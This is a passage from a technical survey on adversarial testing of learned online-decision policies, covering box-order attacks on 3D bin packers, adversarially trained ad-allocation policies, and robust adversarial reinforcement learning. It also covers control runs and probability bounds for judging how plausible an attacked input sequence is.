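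Packer A puts the bar on square 2, next to the first cube. The slab takes the right half, and the last cube goes on top of the first one. Packer A fills the container in all 12 possible orders without knowing which items come next. The cubes and the bar need exactly two squares, and packer A always puts them in the same half. A packer that knew the whole sequence could also fill the container every time.

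The order cube, bar, slab, cube is therefore bad for packer B but not for every packer. An attacker trained against packer B would learn to send the slab right after one cube and the bar, while an attacker trained against packer A would have nothing to learn.

### Later work

The attacker seems to have been used little as a test since 2023. The benchmark by Wang and colleagues includes AR2L, a packer trained with the attacker's help, but tests all its packers on ordinary industrial data. Its results are still relevant to the 2023 ranking. In a geometry-only test on sequences from the household goods factory, DBL scored 0.85 out of 1 overall, PCT 0.91 and MACS 0.22. Utilization makes up 60% of this score, and compactness and speed make up the rest. The factory's long runs of identical boxes are far from random, but they did not expose the weakness that the attacker had found in DBL.

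*Evaluating the Robustness of Deep-Learning Algorithm-Selection Models by Evolving Adversarial Instances* (2024) deliberately leaves the order alone. It attacks networks that predict which simple packing rule will do best on a given list of items, and it changes only the item sizes, and only slightly. The paper notes that reordering the same items can change the packing, but argues that a new order would produce a very different list, while the aim was to find small changes that fool the network. This makes sense for a network that reads the whole list at once, but on a conveyor a change of order is often more realistic than a change of size.

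Lei and colleagues describe STEP, a 2026 method that, like the attacker, puts a learned selector in front of a separate packer. The selector learns which box to take from a buffer and leaves the placement to an existing packing policy. Its reward is the reverse of the attacker's, because STEP is meant to help the packer.

Packers have also become better at using a preview. *Effective Online 3D Bin Packing with Lookahead Parcels* (Fang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports that learned packers do worse when batches of different goods arrive one after another, a hard order that arises without any attacker. Its packer uses the known upcoming boxes to search through possible placements, combining a learned policy with random moves in a proportion that depends on those boxes. On real-world data, the packer gained over 10% when the mix of goods shifted, and an average of 4% in online deployment.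 A fair test of such a packer would have to specify whether the attacker may reorder boxes already in the packer's plan. If not, the attacker's window has to begin where the packer's preview ends.

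## Writing whole input sequences: the case of ad allocation

The packing attacker could only choose among boxes already in view. In ad allocation, researchers have let an attacker write the whole input sequence, including what each input contains. This gives the attacker many more ways to make a policy fail, but the evaluator must compute a new offline optimum for every sequence.

### The AdWords problem

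A search engine can sell an ad slot each time someone enters a query. In the AdWords problem, every advertiser has a fixed budget and bids on each slot as it arrives. The policy must give the slot to one advertiser, or to nobody, before the next slot appears. The search engine earns the winner's bid, or the winner's remaining budget if that is less, and the goal is to maximize total revenue.

*Learning Robust Algorithms for Online Allocation Problems Using Adversarial Training* (Zuzic, Wang and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the difficulty with two advertisers, A and B, who each have a budget of 1. Both bid 1 for the first slot, and the policy gives it to A. This uses up A's budget, so if only A bids for the second slot, the total revenue is 1. A planner with foresight would have sold the first slot to B and the second to A, for a revenue of 2. Choosing B first is no safer, because the only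 bid for the second slot might then come from B.

A single bid uses up a whole budget in this example, while most AdWords research assumes small bids. The same trap works with small bids. Suppose A and B each have a budget of 100 and there are 200 slots. A bids 1 for every slot, and B bids 0.99 for each of the first 100 and nothing for the rest. The offline optimum is 199.

The Greedy rule gives each slot to the advertiser who would pay most for it. In this example, it spends A's whole budget on the first 100 slots and earns 100, about half the optimum. *A Survey of Adwords Problem With Small Bids In a Primal-dual Setting* (2019) proves that with small bids, Greedy always earns at least half the optimum. The optimal allocation cannot earn more than Greedy did from the advertisers whose budgets Greedy used up. The other advertisers always had money left, so Greedy earned at least as much on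 each slot that the optimal allocation sells to them. Each of these two parts of the optimum is therefore at most Greedy's total revenue, so the optimum is at most twice that revenue.

MSVV, named after the initials of its inventors (Mehta, Saberi, Vazirani and Vazirani), holds back advertisers who have already spent a lot. It gives the slot to the advertiser with the highest scaled bid,

$$v_i\left(1-e^{-s_i}\right),$$

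where $v_i$ is advertiser $i$'s bid and $s_i$ is the fraction of the budget that remains. An advertiser who bids 0.8 with half the budget left gets a scaled bid of 0.31 and loses to one who bids 0.6 with a full budget, whose scaled bid is 0.38. In the 200-slot example, MSVV splits the first 100 slots almost evenly, so A can still pay for about 50 of the later ones. It earns 75% of the optimum.

For small bids, MSVV guarantees a share of $1-1/e$, about 63%, and no online algorithm can guarantee more. Without the small-bid assumption, no online algorithm can have a competitive ratio above 0.612, according to *Adwords with Unknown Budgets and Beyond* (2021).

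### Hard sequences from theory

The proof of the 63% limit uses a family of inputs called triangular. In a small version, five advertisers each have a budget of 5, and there are 25 slots. All five bid 1 for each of the first five slots, and one drops out after every fifth slot. A planner with foresight sells each group of five slots to the advertiser about to drop out, and earns 25.

An online policy cannot predict who that will be, so its best strategy is to spread the spending evenly. After 15 slots, the two advertisers who will bid again have each spent about 3.9 of their 5. Together they can pay for only 2.2 more slots, for a total of 17.2 slots, or 69% of the optimum. With more advertisers and slots, this share falls toward 63%.

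Kong, Liaw and colleagues (2019), in *A New Dog Learns Old Tricks*, trained neural networks on such inputs. They reasoned that a policy that does well on the hardest known inputs has probably learned part of the best rule. But Greedy with random tie-breaking also does well on triangular inputs, so they added a second family, called thick-z, for the version where all bids are 0 or 1. In thick-z inputs, half the advertisers bid on every early slot and are also the only bidders for the late ones. Greedy spends much of their money early, and the other half end with money left over because they don't bid on the late slots.

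The networks learned to favor advertisers with more money left and to demand a higher bid from those who had spent more, although they did not reproduce the best trade-off exactly. This approach works only if theorists have already found the hard inputs. For a related knapsack problem, Kong and colleagues knew of no family of hard inputs, so they had to start building one.

Zuzic and colleagues object that even the hardest inputs may be poor training data on their own. They draw an analogy to rock-paper-scissors. Always playing rock does as well as any other strategy against an opponent who chooses among the three moves at random, but it loses badly to an opponent who notices the pattern. Similarly, a policy can get the best possible score on triangular inputs and still have a serious weakness on other inputs.

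### An attacker that starts from noise

Zuzic and colleagues therefore trained a policy and an attacker against each other, without giving either any hard examples. The attacker is a neural network that turns random numbers into a table of bids with 25 rows, one per slot, and 5 columns, one per advertiser. Each bid is between 0 and 1, and in most experiments each budget is 5. Even if bids could only be 0 or 1, there would be $2^{125}$ possible tables, about 4 × 10<sup>37</sup>. The attacker completes the table before the policy sees the first row, so it is a fixed attacker.

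**Scoring.** A program feeds the table to the policy row by row and divides the revenue by the offline optimum. Without this division, the attacker could simply set every bid to zero, which earns nothing under any policy. The optimum comes from a linear program, a standard type of problem that solvers handle quickly:

$$\max_x \sum_{i,j} v_{ij}x_{ij} \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_i x_{ij} \le 1, \quad \sum_j v_{ij}x_{ij} \le B_i, \quad x_{ij} \ge 0.$$

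Here $x_{ij}$ is the share of slot $j$ that goes to advertiser $i$, and $B_i$ is that advertiser's budget. The constraints ensure that no slot is sold twice and no advertiser overspends.

Both networks learn by following the gradient of the score, so the score has to change smoothly with the bids. During training, the policy may therefore split a slot, so that an advertiser with a 60% chance of winning it gets 60% of it. Needing a smooth score is a stronger requirement than in packing, where Pan and colleagues' attacker needed only the final utilization.

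Every 100 rounds, the attacker writes 100 new tables and the program draws 100 old ones from a store of hard cases. The program then stores whichever of these tables the current policy handles worst. The policy trains only on stored tables, each time on the worst of 100 drawn at random. Training a good attacker takes far more steps than improving the policy once, so each hard table has to be reused several times. The attacker also often fails to find a hard table, and the policy can then keep training on older ones.

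The program also resets the attacker to random weights every 100 rounds. The policy keeps changing, so an attacker that has converged on one weakness may continue to exploit it after a worse one appears. Resetting the attacker gives it another chance to find the worse weakness, and the store preserves what earlier attackers found.

### What the attacker found

To test the attacker on its own, Zuzic and colleagues trained it against Greedy and MSVV, two algorithms with known worst cases. The table gives revenue as a share of the optimum for 25 slots and 5 advertisers.

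| Rule | Average on hand-made hard inputs | Worst table the attacker found | Known worst case for small bids |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 0.636 (thick-z) | 0.512 | 0.5 |
| MSVV | 0.686 (triangular) | 0.640 | 0.632 |

The attacker came close to both known limits and found worse inputs than the hand-made ones of the same size, though comparing a single worst table with an average exaggerates the difference. In Greedy's worst table, the highest bids for the first half of the slots all come from two advertisers whose money the planner saves for the second half. The thick-z inputs use the same trap, but their bids are equal, so Greedy sometimes avoids it through lucky tie-breaking, which the attacker's unequal bids prevent.

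The policy trained against the attacker earned 17.15 on triangular inputs, almost the same as MSVV's 17.16, although it had never trained on them. On thick-z inputs it earned 17.76 against MSVV's 18.01. The difference grew on larger inputs. With 400 slots and 20 advertisers, the policy earned 260 on thick-z inputs, compared with 277 for MSVV and 221 for Greedy.

Zuzic and colleagues also trained a network only on the two hand-made families, following Kong and colleagues. It did well on both at the training size but failed on easy inputs. The earliest tables in the store were little more than random numbers, and Greedy, MSVV and the policy trained against the attacker all did very well on them. The network trained on hand-made cases did even worse on these early tables than on the harder, later ones, probably because the early tables looked nothing like its training data. Testing it on a few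 random tables would have revealed this failure, which an evaluator using only famous hard cases would have missed.

### The same bids in random order

An attacker who writes the whole table chooses both the bids and their order, and theoretical results on random order help separate the effects of the two. Goel and Mehta (2008), in *Online budgeted matching in random input models with applications to Adwords*, proved that Greedy's guarantee rises from 50% to 63% of the optimum when small bids arrive in random order. *A Unified Approach to Online Allocation Algorithms via Randomized Dual Fitting* (2013) extends this to bids as large as the budget, for greedy rules that may split a slot. The linear program does not depend on the order of the slots, so shuffling them leaves the optimum unchanged. Therefore, whatever small bids an attacker writes, Greedy achieves on average at least 63% of the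 optimum once the slots are shuffled.

The recovery can be larger. In the example with 200 slots, A outbids B throughout, so Greedy always sells the first 100 slots to A. Its revenue then depends on how many of the remaining 100 slots B wants.

| Order of the 200 slots | Greedy's revenue | Share of the optimum |
|---|---|---|
| Slots that both want come first | 100 | 50% |
| Random | 149.5 on average | 75% |
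| Slots that both want come last | 199 | 100% |

The hand-made families behave the same way. Greedy reaches the optimum when a triangular or thick-z input arrives in reverse, because the slots with only one bidder come first and use up the budgets of bidders who would otherwise have competed for the remaining slots.

Order matters even more for the best possible rule. *Adwords in a Panorama* (2020) describes an algorithm by Devanur and Hayes that comes close to the optimum when small bids arrive in random order. Under adversarial order, no rule can guarantee more than 63% of the optimum. An attacker therefore needs to control the order, not just the bids, to force a loss of up to 37% on every online rule.

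### Mixing ordinary and attacked data

A policy trained for worst-case inputs can lose revenue on typical ones. To measure this loss, Zuzic and colleagues generated power-law inputs, in which a few large advertisers bid on many of the slots, as in real advertising. They set the budgets so that Greedy would be close to optimal. They then trained several policies on power-law inputs in most steps and on the store of hard cases in the rest.

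| Policy | Power-law inputs | Thick-z inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 0.993 | 0.636 |
| MSVV | 0.939 | 0.714 |
| Trained on ordinary data only | 0.989 | 0.622 |
| Trained with 5% attacked data | 0.985 | 0.687 |
| Trained with 10% attacked data | 0.984 | 0.708 |
| Trained on attacked data only | 0.878 | 0.714 |

The policy trained on ordinary data had become almost a copy of Greedy. Training on 10% attacked data raised the score on thick-z inputs by 8.6 points, nearly to MSVV's level, and lowered it on power-law inputs by only half a point. This would improve the average score if more than about 5.5% of all inputs were as hard as the thick-z ones. However, thick-z is a single known family, and Zuzic and colleagues do not report a new attack on the policies trained with mixed data. Such an attack might have revealed other weaknesses.

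*Learning-Augmented Online Bipartite Fractional Matching* (Choo, Jin and Shin, 2025) analyzes the same trade-off mathematically. Its algorithm receives advice at each step, which could come from a forecast based on ordinary data. The algorithm guarantees one level of performance when the advice is good and a lower level when the advice is wrong. The method extends to AdWords with small bids.

### Composing inputs or reordering them

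Ad allocation suits an attacker who writes the whole input sequence. Advertisers choose their own bids, and Zuzic and colleagues note that some put great effort into working out how the search engine's algorithm behaves. The linear program also makes the optimum quick to compute. When a robot packs boxes from a conveyor, by contrast, customers rarely order goods to confuse it, and the best possible packing is hard to find.

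Reordering a recorded day of ad slots would need only one linear program, and every bid would be real. But it can expose only the failures that the day's bids allow. If no advertiser both bids high in the morning and is needed in the evening, no order of that day's slots will produce Greedy's worst case.

Recent attacks on learned schedulers and network controllers show how much realism can matter. *Blackbox Performance Analysis of LLM-based Network Control* (Alizadeh, Namyar and colleagues, 2026) presents LENS, an attacker trained by reinforcement learning that edits a valid input step by step. After an initial search, LENS replaces each number in the input with alternatives to find which numbers cause the failure, then freezes those and continues to search over the rest. If an edit breaks a limit set by the evaluator, LENS moves the input to the nearest allowed one.

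One of its targets, LMTE, uses a language model to route traffic through a network and had scored above 99.5% on held-out tests. LENS found traffic demands for which LMTE carried less than the optimum by 57.5% of the network's total link capacity. When individual demands and total demand were capped at their highest values in the training data, the shortfall was 15.4%. For Teal, a learned router without a language model, similar limits reduced the shortfall from 64.7% to 9.4%. Most of the shortfall therefore required traffic outside the limits, but a serious weakness remained within them.

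LENS also attacked a language-model scheduler that chooses which jobs get a share of 200 graphics processors. The scheduler's largest shortfall on ordinary tests was 4 units of throughput. LENS found job lists that were close to the training data but produced shortfalls of more than 100 units. These targets receive the whole problem at once, so input order does not cause their failures.

Scoring each input is slow because LENS has to query the target and solve for the optimum, so Alizadeh and colleagues tried scoring only every fourth edit of the traffic demands. The search ran 2.8 times as fast, but the shortfall it found was 13% smaller.

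For some scheduling problems, nobody can compute the optimum in a reasonable time. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Flexible Job Shop Scheduling with Random Job Arrivals* (2026) compares its policy with a solver that has up to 60 seconds to make a new plan whenever a job arrives. The solver is a sensible reference for ordinary tests but a weak one for an order attack. Like the policy, it has no information about future arrivals, so a bad order may hurt both and leave little difference between their results.

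An evaluator can compare two rules without knowing the optimum, as MetaOpt did for network switches. *MOSAIC* (2026) searches for inputs that separate two rules, and Zuzic and colleagues trained an attacker to do the same with Greedy and MSVV. A large difference proves that the losing rule could have done better, but the method misses any weakness that both rules share. In bin packing, the total size of the items gives a lower bound on the number of bins, and this bound is much easier to compute than the optimum.

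In *RAISE*, Liu, Figalli and colleagues (2026) use a lower bound of this kind to measure waste in online packing. A language model writes packing rules, while a separate search looks for the worst mix of item sizes within a set distance of the training data. Each hard case is added to a growing store, much as in the AdWords work. On lists of 5,000 items from five unfamiliar distributions, the best rule wasted 1.7% on average, compared with 1.9% for Best Fit and 4.8% for a rule evolved without attacks. Waste rose to 2.9% when the allowed distance was half the best setting, and to 1.9% when it was five times that setting.

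An attacker can also choose the conditions in which a policy operates. Chen, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *CCLab*, tested congestion controllers, programs that decide how fast a computer sends data over a network. One attacker added noise of up to 50% to a controller's delay measurements, and another wrote the sequence of changes in available bandwidth. The share of bandwidth used by Orca, a learned controller, fell by 8% under noise and 12% under the written sequences. The losses were 3% and 7% for Canopy, also learned, and 10% and 17% for the hand-written TCP Vegas. All three controllers lost more under the bandwidth attack, which left their measurements accurate, but the two attacks have different limits, so the losses are not strictly comparable.

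## Reading the result: order, item selection and plausibility

A policy can lose utilization under an order attack without making a bad decision. Suppose each box covers the whole floor of a column 10 units tall, so the only possible move is to put the next box on top. The stream contains boxes of height 6, 4 and 7, in that order. Without an attacker, the first two boxes fill the column. An attacker with a window of three serves the 4 and then the 7, which doesn't fit, so packing stops at 40% utilization.

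Keeping the 6 out accounts for 30 points of this loss, because the 4 and the 7 can fill at most 70% of the column. This is the selection effect, the damage an attack does by changing which inputs the policy receives. It arises because packing ends before the stream does, so the attacker can keep a box out by holding it back long enough. The other 30 points come from serving the 4 before the 7. An evaluator has to separate these effects before blaming a policy, and also check whether the order could occur in service.

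### Large boxes that never arrive

Pan and colleagues counted the sizes of the boxes that PCT received in the setting where all side lengths from 1 to 5 are equally common. With windows of 15 and 20, the attacker favored small boxes at the start and chose sizes almost evenly later. Their explanation is that small boxes at the bottom seldom form a surface that can support later boxes. Some large boxes also arrived early, so the attacker was not simply sorting by size.

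The number of boxes each packer placed gives a measure of this shift. The container holds 1,000 units, so dividing the filled volume by the number of packed boxes gives the average volume of a packed box.

| Packer | Boxes packed, no attack | Boxes packed, window 20 | Units per box, no attack | Units per box, window 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PCT | 30.0 | 21.8 | 25.5 | 18.6 |
| CDRL | 29.1 | 29.9 | 25.5 | 17.1 |
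| HMM | 22.6 | 24.1 | 24.8 | 16.8 |
| MACS | 21.5 | 27.0 | 24.7 | 14.2 |
| LSAH | 24.6 | 21.3 | 24.8 | 16.7 |
| BMF | 24.8 | 22.1 | 25.0 | 15.2 |
| OnlineBPH | 25.8 | 14.1 | 24.8 | 15.9 |
| DBL | 25.8 | 8.5 | 24.7 | 25.1 |

MACS packed more boxes under attack than without it, but filled 38.3% of the container instead of 53.0%. CDRL also packed slightly more boxes, so its loss came entirely from their smaller size. For PCT, the number of boxes and their average volume both fell by 27%. DBL packed only a third as many boxes, but they were as large as without the attack, so a shift toward small boxes cannot explain its loss.

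The boxes left unpacked were correspondingly large. Each packed box brings one new box into view, so an attack on PCT with a window of 20 draws 41.8 boxes on average, of which 20 are still waiting when packing stops. The attacker cannot influence which boxes join the line, so the drawn boxes average 27 units each, or about 1,129 in total. PCT packed 405 of these units, so the 20 waiting boxes averaged 36 units, about twice as much as the packed ones. The same calculation for DBL gives 28 units, close to the average of 27 for all drawn boxes.

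Some selection occurs even without an attacker, because the box that ends the packing is usually large. In that setting, PCT draws 31 boxes and packs 30, and the one that doesn't fit averages about 70 units.

These figures show that the attacker changed the mix of boxes, but they do not show how much damage the new mix did. Smaller boxes do not necessarily leave a container emptier, since eight unit cubes fit wherever a 2 × 2 × 2 cube does. Fang and colleagues tested packers on real parcels from JD Logistics and looked separately at bins where the incoming parcels differed from the usual mix. In those bins PCT packed 36.4 parcels, compared with 34.1 over all bins, but filled 46.0% of the space instead of 54.0%. The pattern seen for MACS therefore also occurs without an attacker.

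On the same unusual bins, DBL's utilization rose from 36.8% to 42.3%, so the smaller parcels did not cause PCT's loss. An exhaustive search that knew the next three parcels and used PCT's own estimates of what would follow reached 54.0%, so at least 8 points of PCT's shortfall were avoidable with a short preview. Anyone evaluating an order attack needs similar comparisons.

### Control runs

A rearranged identity from Fang and colleagues shows what the comparisons have to measure. Take a policy $\pi$ that is the best possible on its training distribution $D$ and now receives inputs from another distribution $D_x$. Its drop in expected utilization $V$ is

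$$V_D^{\pi} - V_{D_x}^{\pi} = \left(V_D^{*} - V_{D_x}^{*}\right) + \left(V_{D_x}^{*} - V_{D_x}^{\pi}\right),$$

where a star marks the best result that any policy could achieve. The first bracket is the loss that every policy would suffer because the inputs are harder. The second is the loss that a better policy would have avoided. Nobody can compute the starred terms exactly for realistic packing, but control runs can give a rough idea of them.

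**Shuffling the served boxes.** The evaluator pools the boxes that the attacker served over many episodes, then draws from the pool at random until packing stops. This preserves the mix of sizes but removes the order. Suppose a policy fills 77% of the container on ordinary streams and 41% under attack. If it fills 75% with boxes drawn from the pool, nearly all the loss came from order. If it fills only 43%, the policy handles this mix badly in almost any order, and training with more small boxes might help it more than training on the attacker's sequences. The attacker's tendency to serve small boxes early counts as an order effect in this test, because random drawing removes it.

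If the boxes of a single episode are shuffled, their total volume limits the score. Against PCT with a window of 20, the packed boxes averaged 405 units and the box that ended the packing had at most 125, so on average no shuffle of such a list could fill more than 53% of the container. A single list should instead be judged by how often the policy packs every box, including the one that didn't fit before. If the policy does so in most shuffles, the original order caused the failure.

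The attacker must serve every box in a fixed set. When a box doesn't fit, the policy starts another container and continues, and its score is the number of containers it uses. The attacker can still delay a large box but can't withhold it. If the attack does little harm under this rule, its earlier success came mostly from choosing which boxes to serve.

To run this control with a single container, the evaluator can divide the container's full volume into boxes, which guarantees that some packing fits them all. For other sets, the boxes' total volume is an upper limit on the score. In tests by Shi and Majewicz Fey, one set of 60 boxes had a total volume equal to 86.6% of the container's. Their policy filled 73.4% of the container, or 85% of the boxes' total volume.

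A program that picks at random from the attacker's window, ignoring the container, can be used to check the test itself. If the boxes are independent draws, random picking leaves the stream statistically unchanged, so a policy that sees only the front box should score the same as it does without an attack. Any clear difference points to a mistake in the test program. On a recorded stream, random picking breaks up runs of similar boxes, so a difference in score shows how much the policy depends on those runs.

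A program that always serves the smallest box in the window is a more informative comparison. It withholds large boxes, as a trained attacker might, but ignores the gaps in the container. If it does nearly as much damage as the trained attacker, holding back large boxes is enough to explain the result. If the trained attacker does far more damage, it has probably learned which box fits worst in the gaps the policy leaves.

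**Solving for the best packing.** A planner that knows the whole sequence in advance tries to place the same boxes in the same order. If it can place them all, including the one that ended the policy's packing, the failure was avoidable with foresight. If no planner can, the sequence was impossible to pack, as when the attacker sends a ninth cube of side 4 to the 10-unit container. If the solver runs out of time, the result is inconclusive unless the boxes' total volume exceeds the container's, which proves the sequence impossible.

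Comparing the planner's utilization with the policy's would make the policy look better than it is, because the policy's failure cut the list of served boxes short. In the PCT example, even a perfect planner could reach only 53% utilization on average with the served boxes, but if PCT had placed the last box, the attacker would have had to send another. The evaluator can correct for this by adding the waiting boxes to the end of the list in their original order and finding the best packing of the longer sequence.

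### Comparing two policies

A poorly trained attacker makes its target look robust, so each policy's attacker should train on the same number of simulated placements. Pan and colleagues gave their attackers the same learning rate, number of parallel simulations and batch length. Equal training time would give attackers unequal practice, because some policies take longer to make decisions. On factory data from the RoboBPP benchmark, Wang and colleagues measured decision times of 0.004 seconds for LSAH and 1.5 seconds for AR2L. In an hour, an attacker would get more than 300 times as much practice against LSAH, and AR2L might seem robust only because it is slow. Even with equal practice, an attacker can be undertrained, so training should continue until none of them is improving.

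Repeated training runs are also necessary, because reinforcement learning can give different results from different random starting weights. Pan and colleagues report only the spread across test sequences, which they describe as common practice in online packing. That spread does not show whether an attacker from a second training run would have found a worse weakness.

An evaluator could train five attackers for each policy, choose the most damaging using one set of streams, and report its result on a new set. Using the same streams for both steps would exaggerate the damage, since the chosen attacker may have done well partly by luck. If the five attackers' results for one policy range from 40% to 55%, a 5-point difference between two policies is weak evidence that either is more robust.

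Another check is to swap the attackers. Suppose policy A scores 60% against its own attacker but 50% against the one trained on policy B. Then A's attacker missed a weakness, and 50% is the better estimate of A's worst case. If each attacker mainly lowers the score of the policy it was trained on, the policies have different weaknesses. If both attackers lower both scores about equally, the attackers may be relying on a mix of boxes that is hard for any policy, which the control runs can test. The evaluator should replay each attacker's old sequences and also let it respond to the new policy's container, because a sequence chosen to exploit the gaps one policy leaves may be harmless to another.

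A simpler comparison uses the same orders for every policy. *Game-Theoretic Co-Evolution for LLM-Based Heuristic Discovery* (2026) tests one-dimensional packing rules this way, with random orders and with items sorted from smallest to largest. Because the orders don't depend on the rule being tested, no rule can score well just because the attack on it was weak. But a few standard orders may miss a policy's particular weakness, so it is best to report results for both tailored attacks and shared orders.

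Even a fair comparison can prove only that a policy is fragile. It can't prove that a rival policy is safer in the worst case, because the rival may do worse on an input order that no attacker found.

### How likely a bad order is

Pan and colleagues write that reordering can explore worst cases "without compromising realism". Every box is genuine, but the sequence may still be very unlikely. If boxes are drawn independently and the policy sees only the front box, we can work out how much the window guarantees with a short argument.

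Let $q$ be the probability that an attacker with a window of $N$ forces a given failure, such as utilization below 45%, in at most $T$ choices, including the choice of the box that ends the packing. Let $p$ be the probability of the same failure on an ordinary stream.

1. Replace the attacker with a program that picks each box in the window with probability $1/N$. It ignores the boxes' sizes, so the policy receives an ordinary stream and fails with probability $p$.
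2. At each step, the program picks the box that the attacker would have picked with probability $1/N$, whatever happened earlier.
3. It therefore matches all of the attacker's choices with probability at least $1/N^T$. When it does, the policy receives exactly the attacker's sequence.

It follows that

$$p \ge \frac{q}{N^T}.$$

With a window of 5 and 20 choices, the divisor is $5^{20}$, or about $10^{14}$. Even if the attacker always succeeds, the guarantee is only that the failure occurs at least about once in $10^{14}$ ordinary containers. A warehouse that fills 1,000 containers a day would take about 260 million years to fill that many. The true probability may be much higher, because many other sequences can cause the same failure, but reordering alone does not make a case plausible.

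The same argument works for a list in random order, but not if the policy has a preview, because the random program also reorders the boxes the policy has already seen.

The guarantee is much stronger if the attacker needs to intervene only a few times. Suppose it moves a box forward at $k$ of the $T$ steps and otherwise serves the front box. The random program can imitate this by moving a box forward with probability $k/T$, each of the $N-1$ other boxes being equally likely. The bound becomes

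$$p \ge q\left(1-\frac{k}{T}\right)^{T-k}\left(\frac{k}{T(N-1)}\right)^{k}.$$

For three moves in 20 steps and a window of 5, this is about $q/300{,}000$. If the attacker always succeeded with three moves, we could expect the failure at least about once a year in the warehouse with 1,000 containers a day.

To find such cases, the evaluator can replay a bad sequence and undo the attacker's moves one at a time, restoring a move only if the failure disappears without it. Here $q$ is the share of streams on which three or fewer moves are enough to cause a failure. The shortened attack also makes the failure easier to understand, because fewer boxes are out of place.

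An evaluator can also estimate $p$ from the attack runs themselves. The attacker of Pan and colleagues gives every box in the window some probability $\pi(i_t)$ of being served, so

$$p = \mathbb{E}_{\text{attack}}\left[F\prod_{t}\frac{1/N}{\pi(i_t)}\right],$$

where $F$ is 1 if the failure occurs and 0 otherwise, and $i_t$ is the box served at step $t$. This method, known as importance sampling, gives little weight to sequences that the attacker produces far more often than chance would. If the attacker is very sure of its choices, a few rare runs dominate the average and the estimate becomes unreliable. A milder attacker that still causes the failure fairly often gives a better estimate.

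### What real arrival records show

These calculations assume that arrivals are random, but in many warehouses they are not. If each box is drawn independently from 125 equally common types, the chance that 20 boxes in a row are identical is about 1 in 7 × 10<sup>39</sup>. On a production line that packs one product at a time, such a run is routine. Conversely, an attacker might alternate between two products that the line never runs on the same day.

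The household goods data in RoboBPP come in an order that is neither random nor adversarial, with long runs of identical boxes. Wang and colleagues tested 12 packers on 30 consecutive stretches of this stream, using three versions of the test: one with geometry alone, one with gravity and collisions, and one that also simulates the robot arm. In the last two, packing ends if the stack collapses. The table gives utilization in percent for AR2L, which was trained with an order attacker, and for the seven packers that Pan and colleagues had also attacked.

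| Packer | Geometry only | With gravity | With robot arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| AR2L | 67.3 | 22.9 | 22.6 |
| PCT | 65.9 | 39.2 | 38.3 |
| LSAH | 61.9 | 37.3 | 30.4 |
| DBL | 61.7 | 38.5 | 35.9 |
| HMM | 57.9 | 39.8 | 8.3 |
| OnlineBPH | 50.0 | 11.6 | 11.8 |
| MACS | 44.5 | 7.0 | 4.7 |
| CDRL | 42.5 | 21.0 | 8.0 |

CDRL had the highest utilization under the strongest order attack but the lowest in this table's geometry-only test. DBL had the lowest under that attack but performed well in the geometry-only test. The experiments differ in more than the order: the benchmark uses different boxes and containers, its learned packers were retrained, and its version of CDRL may be different. Even so, the ranking under attack did not predict performance on this production line well.

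AR2L's lead of 1.4 points over PCT is too small to attribute to its training against an attacker. PCT's utilization varied by 6 points between random sequences in the earlier experiment. If the variation is similar here, an average over 30 stretches would have a sampling error of about 1 point.

Gravity lowered results by more than the difference between most packers. With the boxes in the same order, PCT lost 27 points and AR2L lost 44. An attacker that trains in a geometric simulation, even one with a simple stability rule, may miss orders that make a real stack topple. The evaluator can replay the worst orders in a physics simulator, but the attacker would have to train in that simulator to find the orders that cause collapses.

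Grocery orders are another source of real sequences. *Operationally Guided Placement-Aware Learning for Industrial Online 3D Bin Packing* (2026) uses 1,500 pallet orders from a public dataset, each with a fixed item sequence and, where available, the items' weights and product groups. Orders like these suit the control in which the attacker must present every item in the set, because the warehouse has to ship everything the customer bought.

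The parcel stream from Fang and colleagues is structured differently because sorting centers with little space unload trucks one after another. A batch of clothes in similar packages may therefore follow a batch of food in packages of many sizes. The team rebuilt the stream by sorting robot records by arrival time. It has only 882 parcels, and the tests use overlapping stretches of 100 parcels, each starting one parcel after the previous stretch. This gives up to 783 test stretches but at most eight that don't overlap, so the averages are less certain than a reader might expect from the number of tests.

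Their packer checks whether upcoming parcels are familiar by multiplying the frequencies of the next three parcel types in the training data. Exhaustive search gained most over PCT on batches that were improbable given those data. But multiplying frequencies treats successive parcels as independent, so three unusual parcels from the same truck get a very low probability even if that truck comes every day. A low value is a reasonable warning that the parcels are unfamiliar to the policy, but a poor estimate of how often the situation occurs.

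A better test of plausibility is to compare an attacked sequence with many recorded ones. Useful measures include the length of runs, the longest delay of any box, and how much box volumes vary within 30 successive boxes. Fang and colleagues used the last of these to compare days in their live trial. An attacked sequence outside the recorded range on any measure is probably unrealistic. It might still be impossible even if it is within the range on all of them, because the measures can miss constraints such as two products sharing a machine.

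The evaluator can also limit the attack to orders that preserve some of the stream's structure. At a sorting center, the attacker could change the order in which trucks unload but leave the parcels within each truck in their recorded order. Ten trucks allow 3.6 million orders, enough to make a search worthwhile. A traffic delay could produce a bad order of this kind, so the evaluator doesn't need to assume independent draws to consider it plausible.

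## Training on bad orders and testing again

To fix a weakness that an attack has exposed, researchers can train the policy on the bad orders. But a fixed set of bad orders soon becomes less useful, because the policy learns to handle them and may develop new weaknesses in the process. Researchers therefore usually train the policy and an attacker in turns.

### Training only against the attacker

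The standard method of this kind is RARL, which *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (2017) introduced for simulated robots. It treats the errors in a simulator as extra forces on the robot and trains a second network to apply those forces where they do the most harm. In packing, the attacker reorders boxes instead. Training repeats two steps:

1. Hold the packer fixed and train the attacker to lower its utilization.
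2. Hold the attacker fixed and train the packer on the sequences that the attacker produces.

Ideally, training ends in an equilibrium, where neither side can gain by changing alone. *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning via Bounded Rationality Curricula* (2023) trains one side at a time because this point can be prohibitively hard to find with neural networks. According to *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning with Risk Sensitivity and Critic Consistency Regularization* (2026), later studies found that RARL, which alternates in this way, can be unstable even on simple linear control problems and has no explicit means of avoiding rare catastrophes. The scheme is still in use, and *Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for Robust Control of Fixed-Wing Aircraft under Model Uncertainty* (2025) applies it with PPO to small aircraft.

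Training can also go in circles. The packer fixes one weakness but opens another, the attacker switches to the new one, and the packer forgets how to handle the earlier attacks. In ad allocation, keeping a store of old hard cases guarded against this. Another remedy is fictitious self-play, in which the adversary also learns to reproduce its own average past behavior. *Improving Robustness of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2021) cites a comparison in which fictitious self-play trained more robust policies than RARL, without overfitting to the generated disturbances.

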